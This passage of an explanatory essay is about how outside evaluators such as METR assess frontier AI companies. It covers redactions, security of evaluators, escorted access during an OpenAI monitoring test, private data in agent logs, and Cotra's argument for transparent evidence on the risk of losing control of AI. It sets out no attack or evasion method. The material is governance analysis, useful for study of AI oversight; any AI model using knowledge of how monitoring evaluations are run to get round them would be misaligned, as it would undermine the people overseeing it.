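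Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. In the November assessment, it said its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. A detailed account of why research is going faster would also help rivals, so publishing it could increase the danger that METR was trying to measure.

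Companies also worry that evaluators will pass their secrets to competitors or let them be stolen. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But an evaluator that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target, so a company has reason to ask how its secrets will be protected.

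A company can let evaluators see sensitive material without letting them take it away. In the OpenAI monitoring test, the outside researchers worked under escort on company devices that never left the building. This protects the data but makes mistakes harder to correct, because evaluators can't recheck a result after they leave. Wijk and colleagues ran some experiments on the smaller set of transcripts from their earlier visits and couldn't repeat them on the full set, so some of their findings may leave out relevant events. An escort may also discourage employees from speaking freely. Interviews would be more useful if employees could talk to evaluators alone, and if reports identified employees by role or not at all.

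Logs can also contain private information about users, such as an agent's browser history, an example Ezell and colleagues give. An evaluator often needs these details to understand an incident but seldom needs to publish them, so it makes sense to limit publication more tightly than access. Redactions for legal privilege need more care, because a company could have its lawyers run an internal investigation and then claim that the findings were privileged. An evaluator should therefore be able to get the underlying logs separately.

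Redaction statements help readers judge how much is missing. In the Hugging Face report, the investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. METR's November assessment included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The OpenAI monitoring test had no such protection, so readers of the published summary can't tell whether a gap reflects a lack of evidence or a redaction.

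Even with a good redaction statement, readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on that trust. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion. She argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too immature for private audits, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing every receipt because accountants agree on the rules. AI evaluators have no such agreement yet, so they need to show each other the evidence.

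The November assessment illustrates her concern. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Anthropic could give the same private data to a second team with no commercial ties to the company, and let that team publish its conclusion before seeing METR's. If the teams disagreed, readers would know that the answer depended on judgement, even if they never saw the data.
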